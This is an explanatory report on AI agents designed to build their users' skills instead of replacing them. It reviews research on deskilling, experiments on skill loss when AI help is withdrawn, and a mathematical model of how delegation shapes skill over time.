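# Personal AI agents that build their users' skills instead of replacing them

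## What is a skill-building agent?

A skill-building agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person and is also designed to improve what that person can do without it. The idea combines the older fields of automation, in which engineers build machines to take over people's tasks, and tutoring, in which a teacher or program helps a learner until the learner can manage alone. For a long time, few products did both. Calculators, for example, did sums but didn't teach arithmetic. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can either do a task or teach it in response to the same request, so someone now has to decide which they should do.

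This report covers personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for one person over time, with access to that person's tools and history. A basic chatbot, by contrast, returns an answer and stops. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that run without constant human input, start actions towards a goal and adapt as circumstances change. Agents can also use outside tools, such as databases, and they keep a memory from one session to the next. This report uses "principal" and "user" interchangeably for the person an agent acts for.

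The owner of a small bakery needs a cash-flow forecast each month, a week-by-week table of the money she expects to come in and go out, to see whether her bank account will run out. Suppose she starts the month with £8,000. The shop takes £5,000 a week, and wages and ingredients cost £5,500 a week. Rent of £2,500 is due in week one and a tax bill of £5,000 in week three. Several cafés owe her £6,000 for bread, due in week two. If they pay on time, her account never drops below £4,500. If they pay two weeks late, she still ends the month with £4,500, but she is £1,000 overdrawn in week three. The arithmetic is easy, but the quality of the forecast depends on when she assumes the cafés will pay.

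When she hands the forecast to an agent, she is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to read a rotated image or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The term can easily be extended to any mental task that a person hands to notes, a calculator or an AI, and it does not imply that doing so is wise or unwise.

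Offloading can leave the bakery owner without a skill in two ways. If she made her own forecasts for ten years, stopped when the agent arrived and can no longer make one, that is deskilling. If she opened the bakery last spring and the agent has made every forecast, so that she never learned how, that is never-skilling. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together for medicine, along with mis-skilling, in which a person learns the AI's mistakes as knowledge. Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling because nobody sees a decline. It is also less well documented in medical training, where people worry about it most. According to The Next Web's news report *Never-skilling*, researchers who warn of it among medical trainees concede that there is no direct evidence from medical training. They rely on learning theory and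 on indirect evidence, including a trial in which software developers who learned a new tool with AI help did worse on a quiz minutes later.

### Why good results with help are weak evidence of learning

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while AI help is available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does the same kind of task after that help is removed. The bakery owner's assisted performance may be excellent from the first month. Her unassisted performance is how good a forecast she could make for the bank if the agent were offline.

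Psychologists made a closely related distinction, between learning and performance, long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "learning" only for relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that carry over to new situations. Researchers call this carrying over "transfer". "Performance" is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it rises and falls for many temporary reasons.

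Their review collects cases in which performance does not reflect learning. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end of the maze made many errors, and a group that found no food until day 11 made about as many up to then. Once the food appeared, that group's errors fell almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start. The rats had been learning the maze before then but had no reason to avoid errors.

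The opposite case, in which people perform better but learn less, matters more for AI. Rohrer and Taylor had people practise finding the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group did four problems on one shape before moving to the next, while the other got the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. Baddeley and Longman found something similar when the British Postal Service asked them how postal workers should learn to type new postcodes. Workers who crammed their practice reached the required standard in fewer days, but those who spread it out retained the skill better.

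None of these experiments involved AI, and they varied the timing and order of practice rather than the amount of help. They still show that the method with better scores during practice can be the one that teaches less. Help from a capable agent raises those scores directly, whether or not the person learns, so they become an even poorer guide to learning. A run of accurate forecasts made with her agent does not show whether the bakery owner learned anything. Her own impression is not much better as evidence, because Soderstrom and Bjork also review studies in which learners mistake present ease for lasting learning, and some then come to prefer the method that teaches them less.

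The remedy is to test the bakery owner later, without help, on a task slightly different from the one she practised. That could mean filling in a blank forecast for a month that includes a new loan repayment.

### Three designs for the same job

Suppose her forecast takes three hours to make by hand. An agent could handle it in three ways. The times in the table are illustrative guesses.

| Design | What it optimises | Her time each month |
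|---|---|---|
| Task agent: does the task | The quality and speed of the finished forecast | 5 minutes to read and approve |
| Tutor: teaches and does no task | Her unassisted performance | 3 hours on the forecast, plus 1 hour of lessons |
| Skill-building agent: teaches while it does the task | The finished forecast and her unassisted performance together | 20 minutes in ten months of the year, most of it on one or two lines; 3 hours in the other two, when she fills in the whole table |

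The task agent collects the bank records and unpaid invoices, fills in the table, warns her about week three and perhaps drafts a polite email to the cafés. Over a year she spends one hour on forecasts instead of 36. Most developers build towards something like this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the field largely measures agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and by those measures the task agent wins easily. But when it makes a mistake about the cafés, she will catch it only if she still knows to check that line.

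The tutor explains why a profitable business can run out of cash, has her build a forecast for an imaginary bakery, and then comments on the one she makes for her own business. It deliberately withholds answers. Woollaston and colleagues recommend designs in which the agent gives a stuck student clues about where to look, but not the solution. She has to make the forecasts herself, so the tutor takes 48 hours of her time in the first year, or somewhat less as she speeds up. She may reasonably object that she got an agent to save time. The extra time doesn't guarantee much, either. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a two-year trial that assigned whole groups of students at random. In that trial, a tutor that coached rather than answered produced small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software.

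The skill-building agent fills in the shop takings, wages, rent and tax in her forecast from her records, then asks when she expects the cafés to pay before it shows its own estimate. She types "week two". The agent shows her how late the same cafés paid over the past year and how that would affect week three. The forecast is ready the same morning. The next month, the agent asks her to estimate a different line, and twice a year it has her fill in the whole table by hand before it shows its own. This takes her a little over nine hours a year, compared with one hour with the task agent.

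Asking the owner first makes her do some work, and it also keeps the agent's number from pulling hers towards it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this device, in which the user records a view before seeing the agent's, and call it "pre-commitment". The choice of line matters as well. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, designers should decide which parts of an activity to leave to the person, and worry less about how much help to give or how much effort to demand. Twenty minutes of retyping bank figures would teach the owner next to nothing about cash, unlike twenty minutes of thinking about late payers.

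Whether one system can both build a user's skill and perform the task well is an empirical question. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) studies it for tasks in which a person and a machine share control. Its method steers users towards situations they can learn from while keeping task performance high, and the paper reports that this can help prevent skill loss. Its intended settings include performance driving, surgical training and rehabilitation. Success in driving gives only modest reason to expect success with the bakery owner's accounts, because a driver finds out at the next corner whether she judged the last one well, while the bakery owner finds out how she did about once a month.

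### Who wants such an agent, and who doubts the need

The fullest theoretical case comes from the education researchers Yan and Gašević (2026), whose *Agentivism* proposes a learning theory of the same name for a time when people can hand much of their thinking to machines. They argue that older theories explain only parts of the problem. Behaviourism, which studies how rewards shape behaviour, can explain why AI use becomes a habit, since it is quick and pleasant. Cognitivism, which studies memory and mental effort, can explain how handing work to AI reduces that effort. Neither explains when the person gains the competence.

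Their answer has four parts. The learner delegates selectively, but still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as good evidence. She checks what the AI produces. She then reworks it until she can explain why it is right, say when it would fail and adapt it to a new case, which Yan and Gašević call "reconstructive internalization". Finally, she can do the task later with less support. In the bakery, the owner might leave the arithmetic to the agent, check its café line against the invoices, work out for herself why a late payment affects week three but not week four, and build a forecast unaided in the autumn. The theory does not ask people to minimize delegation, so it supports using a skill-building agent rather than going back to working without AI.

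Agentivism is explicitly a framework built on other people's studies. One of its four parts, doing the task later with less support, is a test of learning rather than a cause of it. The theory is useful because it makes six predictions that could turn out false. One is that interfaces that make people verify or justify what they accept will improve their later unassisted work, even though people find them less convenient. Another is that when people do little checking and reworking, their results with AI will correlate only weakly with their later results alone. A third is that repeated easy delegation without any reworking will leave people worse at judging their own competence.

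Research on AI and human agency has reached a similar view. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) criticizes AI developers for treating human skill as fixed, when people form their skills in a world that already includes AI. A measure that scores the human and the AI together cannot detect the slower change in people's skills. The paper recommends that designers favour tools that widen a person's options over tools that replace the person's decisions, and that evaluations include effects on skill. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes "immediate benefit plus longitudinal human gain" as the target, which is close to a definition of the skill-building agent.

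Mitchell and colleagues add a safety argument. Developers and regulators rely on a human to approve what agents do, but long use of agents wears down the skills needed to approve well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in industrial automation in 1983. On this view, the owner still needs to understand cash flow even if she never makes another forecast, because she is the last person who can catch a mistake before the account is overdrawn.

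Doubters ask whether a skill is worth keeping once a machine does the work reliably. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, limits the worry to capacities that are still useful to us. On this argument, handing a task to a machine raises the question of whether the human capacity behind it still matters, but doesn't settle it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in an Atlantic essay excerpted on Bownds's blog in *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), places human capability in networks of people rather than in individuals. For example, nobody alone knows how to make a pencil, yet pencils get made. But in a passage from the same essay, quoted in Petit Fours' *On deskilling, policy work, and good parties* (2025), Appiah also warns of "constitutive de-skilling", the loss of judgment, imagination and empathy. He regards these as daily practices, not as backups for when the machine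 breaks.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes a middle position, arguing that only what it calls fundamental skills need protection. It accepts the use of a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner, but objects to using a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often quickly and several steps into a task. This reply is stronger for an agent that can move the bakery's money than for one that only fills in a table. It seems safe for the owner to leave the table's arithmetic to the agent. An agent with two years of bank records may also predict the cafés'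 payments better than she can, in which case she needs to understand enough to notice when a prediction looks wrong.

People may not need to be able to do the whole job to have that kind of judgement. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe the rise of the expert as "AI orchestrator", who vouches for the quality of work without necessarily being able to do it. They doubt that the supply of such experts is secure, because AI so far seems to be eroding the entry-level work through which people used to gain that judgement.

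## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work?

To test whether people lose skill by handing work to AI, researchers usually let some people use an AI assistant for a task, then take it away and compare them with people who never had it. In most of these experiments, the people who had AI end up no better at the task than the others, and in several they end up worse. But the experiments are short, and the losses are largest among people who asked the AI for finished answers. Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. In one large study, customer-support workers kept some of the gains they had made with the AI when it went down.

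### When the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the US, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. For the first 12 problems, about half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had loaded it with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes.

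Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table shows how people did on the final three problems of each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
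|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues wanted to study people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But participants with the AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group, which had no AI, and only six of the 191 in the AI group. As the researchers point out, the exclusions therefore removed weak solvers from the control group but left them in the AI group.

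In the second experiment, participants first tried three easy problems without the AI, and their results determined who was dropped. The control group also had a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap fell to six points, which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the AI made no difference). The difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Six points is the better estimate for fractions. The third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, found a gap of 13 points and a clear difference in skipping, but it had far fewer participants.

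In all three experiments, extra skipping can account for only about half of the gap in problems solved. The rest comes from wrong answers. But it's unlikely that anyone forgot how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Some of the drop probably comes from people who hadn't warmed up, or who were annoyed to lose the assistant and tried less hard. Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight away, so we don't know whether the drop would have lasted until the next day.

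At the end of the second experiment, 61% of people in the AI group said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Once the AI was gone, the people who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%.

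Liu and colleagues randomly decided who had the AI, but the participants decided how to use it, so the study doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. People who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Chat logs confirm that most of them never sent the assistant a message, so it can't have caused their high scores. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The test beforehand found no significant difference between the groups, but with only three easy problems it would have missed a modest one. Similarly, people who wanted to be done quickly may have asked for answers and also rushed the last three problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* has the same weakness. In its logic-puzzle data (2026), people who had asked for help later solved fewer puzzles a minute without it (3.42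 against 3.86), but they had chosen to ask.

### Learning something new with AI at hand

Most adults learned fractions at school, so Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether people use a skill they already have. But the bakery owner who opened last spring has never made a forecast. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a case closer to hers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. The 52 developers in the final sample had up to 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on the older GPT-4o model, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without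 AI, on the ideas they had just used.

The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, meaning 17 percentage points. *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the two researchers did the work, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, and the chart in the same summary puts the group without AI at about 65%. So the gap is 15 to 17 percentage points, and the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the group without AI. With 52 people, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010).

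In return, the AI group saved little time, finishing in roughly 23 minutes on average instead of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. But everyone with the assistant finished both features, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up time they might have saved.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and saw that developers without AI were losing time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. They gave everyone syntax hints in the main study, and the clear time advantage disappeared. Part of the AI's speedup in the pilot had come from help with syntax, which participants weren't there to learn.

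The two groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain an error in code, and least on questions about reading code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the task (a median of three, versus one), including errors caused by misunderstanding Trio, and had to resolve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. The comparison by question type wasn't planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. Still, debugging is the quiz skill closest to checking an agent's work.

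From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin also sorted the developers in the AI group by how they used it.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
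| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

When each row is weighted by its number of people, the twelve developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%, so on these numbers, half of the group accounted for the whole loss.

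Each row covers very few people, and Shen and Tamkin grouped the developers afterwards, by how they had chosen to work. The two people who scored 86% may simply have been good programmers. Still, the people who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, so they didn't trade learning for speed. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, which suggests that effort alone isn't enough for learning.

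Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. The developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so general programming skill didn't prevent the gap among people new to Trio. The study is also limited because the quiz came minutes after the task, the developers earned a flat fee, and they had no need to use Trio again.

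### Better work, but no more knowledge

In a larger trial, with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), AI brought a far bigger benefit and no measurable loss of learning. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran the experiment in spring 2024 and describe it in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026 as *Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers*, according to eSakal's *AI in workplace*. The consultants weren't data scientists, and more than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. Each did two of three 90-minute data science tasks: cleaning data with Python, spotting errors in a statistical analysis, and predicting football results. The researchers picked tasks that GPT-4 got wrong on its own. One group had ChatGPT and a short training session in using it, while the other had a session on Google and the usual help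 sites for programmers.

In the working paper, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. On coding, the consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 points below a benchmark set by BCG's data scientists, and those with it scored 14 below. Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well.

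Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it's on. The comparison fits the performance results, but the learning result is harder to interpret. The consultants took no knowledge test beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether both groups learned nothing or both learned a little. A five-question test would also miss small differences. The trial does show that a consultant could do much better work with ChatGPT and know no more about the subject than a colleague who had struggled with web searches. About half of the 986 consultants randomly assigned to a group didn't finish both tasks, and the rate was similar in the two groups.

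Another result from the trial should worry managers who rely on human oversight of AI. After the experiment, the researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On the four problems it couldn't solve, the consultants who had just spent hours using it were 5 to 10 points more confident than the other group that it could. Although GPT-4 had needed constant correction on these tasks, the consultants who used it came away worse at predicting where it fails.

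A smaller experiment on writing, with 117 people, had a similar outcome. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), ChatGPT's help improved people's essays but made no detectable difference in how much they learned or could transfer to another task.

### Months and years of use

All of these experiments ended within hours. For longer periods, researchers have mostly relied on records of people who were using AI anyway, which makes it much harder to tell what the AI caused.

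Of the studies here, the colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring deskilling directly, because its doctors already had the skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports the main result, from Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After AI-assisted colonoscopy arrived, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about six fewer patients in every hundred.

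If the patients were comparable before and after, that is a serious loss. But the study was observational, and once a clinic has AI for some examinations, the patients examined without it may differ from earlier patients. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had become used to AI doing some of the looking. As with the fractions, we can't tell from the numbers whether people lost skill or made less effort, though a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way.

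Yao's own study is larger and longer, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. He had no record of who used AI, so he combined three possible signs of AI use into a score he calls an "AI-prompt signature": solving more problems on the first try, needing fewer attempts, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among ordinary users, those with a stronger signature after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. A user one standard deviation higher on the score gained about 18 fewer rating points, against an average gain of about 300. Yao found no clear link among users who were also finalists in two elite contests, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school students. Both contests ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among ICPC finalists who started competing in the AI era, those whose practice had moved further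 towards the signature were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055, from 80 observations).

Yao argues that some programmers use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better. The two groups look alike on an open website, but programmers who have skipped practice are unlikely to get through qualifying rounds without AI. This explanation is sensible and predicts the opposite results in the two populations.

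The evidence that AI caused any of this is thin, and Yao acknowledges the problems. The habits didn't shift sharply when ChatGPT came out. At the same stage of their careers, users who joined before either ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot existed looked the same as users who joined later. The increase in first-try solutions was largest on hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have helped most. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so AI may have raised some of the ratings that Yao uses to measure skill. When he loosened his rule for which users counted as active, the elite competitors with a stronger signature improved more slowly too. I would put much less weight on these records than on the experiments, despite the sample size.

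### When people keep what they gained

The main counterexample comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their company phased in an AI assistant that offered suggestions during chats. The workers resolved about 15% more issues on average, and the less skilled ones gained the most. Yao reports that when the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

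This is close to an ideal test of unassisted performance, because the AI became unavailable without notice while people were doing their jobs, and they had used it for ordinary work rather than in a short session for a researcher. However, speed is only one part of good support, and a comparison with workers' own past has to separate what they learned from the AI from what they would have learned anyway with more time on the job. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people always lose skill when AI helps them.

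There is also experimental evidence that AI can help people build skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants. Those with access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, a longer follow-up than in the studies by Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin. As in the other studies, participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts gained the most, and those who used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.

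Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A player could in principle let the computer choose every move, but competitions ban chess computers, and in training the computer takes the place of the opponent, so players still have to choose their own moves.

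### Why the results differ

The most consistent finding across the studies is that how people use AI predicts how much skill they keep. It appears in the studies of fractions and Trio and in Contractor and Reyes's trial. People who ask for explanations or hints do about as well without the AI as people who never had it, or better, while people who take finished answers do worse. Participants in each study chose how to use the AI, so the pattern could reflect differences between the people. A randomized trial in Turkish high schools gives some support for a causal link, because students whose tutor gave hints avoided the later loss that came with ordinary ChatGPT.

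This is discouraging for personal agents. Liu's participants had to type something to get an answer, and some of Shen and Tamkin's developers spent minutes working out what to ask. An agent that prepares a forecast overnight requires neither. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less with such tools than with a chat assistant. They didn't test this, but it follows from their results, since everyone using such an agent would be in the groups that handed over the work.

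Experience is another possible explanation. Experts may be able to use AI safely because they already know the work, while novices who use it may never learn it. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with patent lawyers that partly fits. AI improved the drafts of the lawyers who had it, but on a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers among them beat the control group. The junior lawyers were no better on average, but more of them did either badly or well, which the researchers interpret as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

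This idea doesn't fit the support workers and chess players, because the less skilled among them gained most. Nor does it fit the colonoscopy doctors, who seem to have got worse at something they already knew how to do. A better version might be that people learn from an AI's output when they know enough to understand why it is good. A new support worker can read a clear reply to a billing complaint, see that it works, and use it again the next day. Someone new to Trio can read working code without knowing which line matters. If this is right, years of experience are only a rough guide to how easily someone can learn from an AI's work.

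How long people use AI explains less about what happens to their skills than one might expect. The longer studies have mixed results: over long periods of real work, the colonoscopy doctors appear to have lost some skill, while the support workers kept some of what they had gained. Nobody has run an experiment to test whether a loss that appears after 15 minutes fades by the next morning or builds up over years of daily use.

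In my view, most of the studies can be explained by whether people kept doing the part of the work that the later test required. People who copied answers stopped doing the arithmetic they were later tested on. Developers who had the AI fix their code did little debugging, and that was the skill on which the AI group fell furthest behind. If the AI spots adenomas on the screen, the doctor gets less practice at spotting them. The support workers, by contrast, were still reading and dealing with customers' problems all day, and the chess players were still choosing moves.

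No one has tested this directly across these settings, and it's easy to find such a pattern after seeing the results. A proper test would randomly vary which part of a job the AI does and later test people on each part separately. If the idea is right, it's a reason to have the agent handle the bakery owner's rent and wages while she handles the cafés' payment dates.

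## Why can help that improves each task lower skill in the long run?

Most experiments on skill loss are too short to show the effects of years of AI use, so researchers have turned to mathematical models. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a person's skill and the share of tasks she delegates change over time. Skill grows with practice and decays under delegation, and delegation grows whenever the AI's work looks better than her own. In this model, she can get a better result on each delegated task than she would have gotten herself that day, yet years later have less skill and worse results than if she had never used AI.

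### The two equations

Suppose a person does many similar tasks, such as estimating the lines of a cash-flow forecast. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means her unaided work is as good as it could be. Huang and Vishnoi measure the average error in her work as (1 − s)², so a skill of 0.4 gives an error of 0.36. The AI's skill, a, uses the same scale. Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she hands over to the AI.

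Her skill changes according to this equation:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. It is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn, because Huang and Vishnoi assume that people learn from their errors. The term D·p·s represents decay, which is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. D sets how fast skill decays relative to how fast practice builds it. The factor s(1 − s) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi describe this factor as a mathematical choice, not a finding about how people learn.

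Her delegation level changes according to this equation:

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The term in square brackets is her average error minus the AI's. She delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and k sets how quickly her habits respond. Practice doesn't appear in the equation because she judges only by the quality of the work in front of her. Huang and Vishnoi note that "error" can also cover time and effort. That makes the equation more realistic, since *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports that people asked an AI for help more often when each request cost them less.

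Suppose a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, with D = 2 and k = 3, the paper's default values. The bracket in the skill equation is 0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18, so her skill is rising. The bracket in the delegation equation is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so her delegation is rising too. Her average error is about 0.33 with the AI, compared with 0.36 alone. At this point she is learning and her work has improved, so she has good reason to be pleased.

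### If she always delegates the same share

Suppose first that her delegation level never changes. Her skill then settles where learning and decay cancel out:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + D·p)

With D = 2 and 30% delegated, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. Delegating 10% would leave her at 0.82, and delegating half would leave her at 0.33. If her skill decayed more slowly, with D = 0.2, delegating 30% would leave her at 0.92 instead of 0.54.

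At a fixed level of delegation, a user reaches the same long-run skill wherever she starts. She can lose skill this way, but if she later delegates less, her skill rises to a higher long-run level.

### If she delegates more when the AI does better

Once delegation responds to results, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, the person reaches a skill of 1 and delegates nothing. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0. Between them is a saddle point, a state where both quantities stand still but from which almost any small push sends her towards one outcome or the other. It lies where her skill equals the AI's and her delegation level is

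(1 − a) / (1 − a + D·a)

With an AI skill of 0.5 and D = 2, that is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 0.33.

A dividing line through the saddle point shows the level of delegation, at each level of skill, above which people end up with low skill and below which they end up with high skill. The line never slopes downwards as skill rises, so beginners can delegate the least without ending up with low skill.

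The person in the example, who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks, is on the side where skill eventually falls. If we solve the equations step by step, her skill rises to about 0.43 while her delegation rises to about 40%. By then decay outweighs practice and her skill starts to fall. Her work now compares even worse with the AI's, so she delegates more and practises less. If she had started with the same skill but delegated only 20% at first, her skill would have passed 0.5 when she was delegating about a quarter of her tasks. From then on her work would have been better than the AI's, and she would have delegated less and less.

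Results follow the same course more slowly. In the low-skill outcome the AI does everything, so the average error stays at the AI's 0.25. If she had worked alone, her error would have shrunk towards zero. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts below the AI's skill and uses it will at some point do worse than she would have without it. This is true even of people who end up with high skill, although for them the gap eventually closes.

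### Why a more capable AI makes low skill more likely

The table applies these formulas to better AI systems, with D still at 2. The last column shows how long a person who starts at 0.4 and works alone takes to match the AI. After that point, using the AI can no longer look like the better choice overall. The model's time units don't correspond to days or months, so only their ratios are meaningful.

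| AI's skill | Delegation level at the saddle point | Time to match the AI by working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 103 |

A better AI harms a person's skill in two ways. She delegates more and more until her own work beats the AI's, which takes longer when the AI is better. She also needs a higher skill to beat it, and high skill is harder to maintain. To keep a skill of 0.9, she can delegate only 5% of tasks. So if the AI's skill is 0.9, anyone less skilled than the AI who delegates more than about 5% of tasks is heading for the low-skill outcome.

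The person who started at 0.4 and delegated 20% was safe with an AI of skill 0.5 but would not be with one of skill 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi also let the AI improve over time, which moves the dividing line while people are still learning. An upgrade to someone's agent can therefore put her on the unsafe side of the line even if her habits stay the same.

Overestimating the AI has a similar effect. People delegate as if it were better than it is, and the low-skill region grows. The BCG consultants who became more confident in GPT-4 on problems it couldn't solve made this kind of mistake.

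### What teaching changes

In the equations so far, a person learns nothing from work she delegates. Huang and Vishnoi relax this by letting the AI's work pull her skill towards the AI's level at a rate b. When she delegates everything, her skill no longer falls to 0 but settles at

b × a / (b + D)

With an AI skill of 0.9 and D = 2, her long-run skill is 0.30 if b = 1 and 0.60 if b = 4. If she learns from the AI's work twice as fast as she forgets, her skill stays at two thirds of the AI's, even though she does none of the work herself.

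This version can also match some of the mixed evidence. With b = 4 and everything delegated, a novice's skill rises from 0.2 to 0.60, and an expert's falls from 0.9 to 0.60. That fits the results for customer-support workers and colonoscopy doctors, but not for patent lawyers, since only the senior ones did better afterwards. A model with an adjustable number for learning can match many patterns, so I wouldn't count this as confirmation.

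Teaching has less effect on the habit of delegating. The delegation equation is unchanged, and the person's skill, b × a / (b + D), is always below the AI's, so the AI's work still looks better and the person still delegates everything. The saddle point doesn't move either, because someone who already matches the AI has nothing to learn from it. For someone more skilled than the AI, studying its work lowers her skill towards the AI's level.

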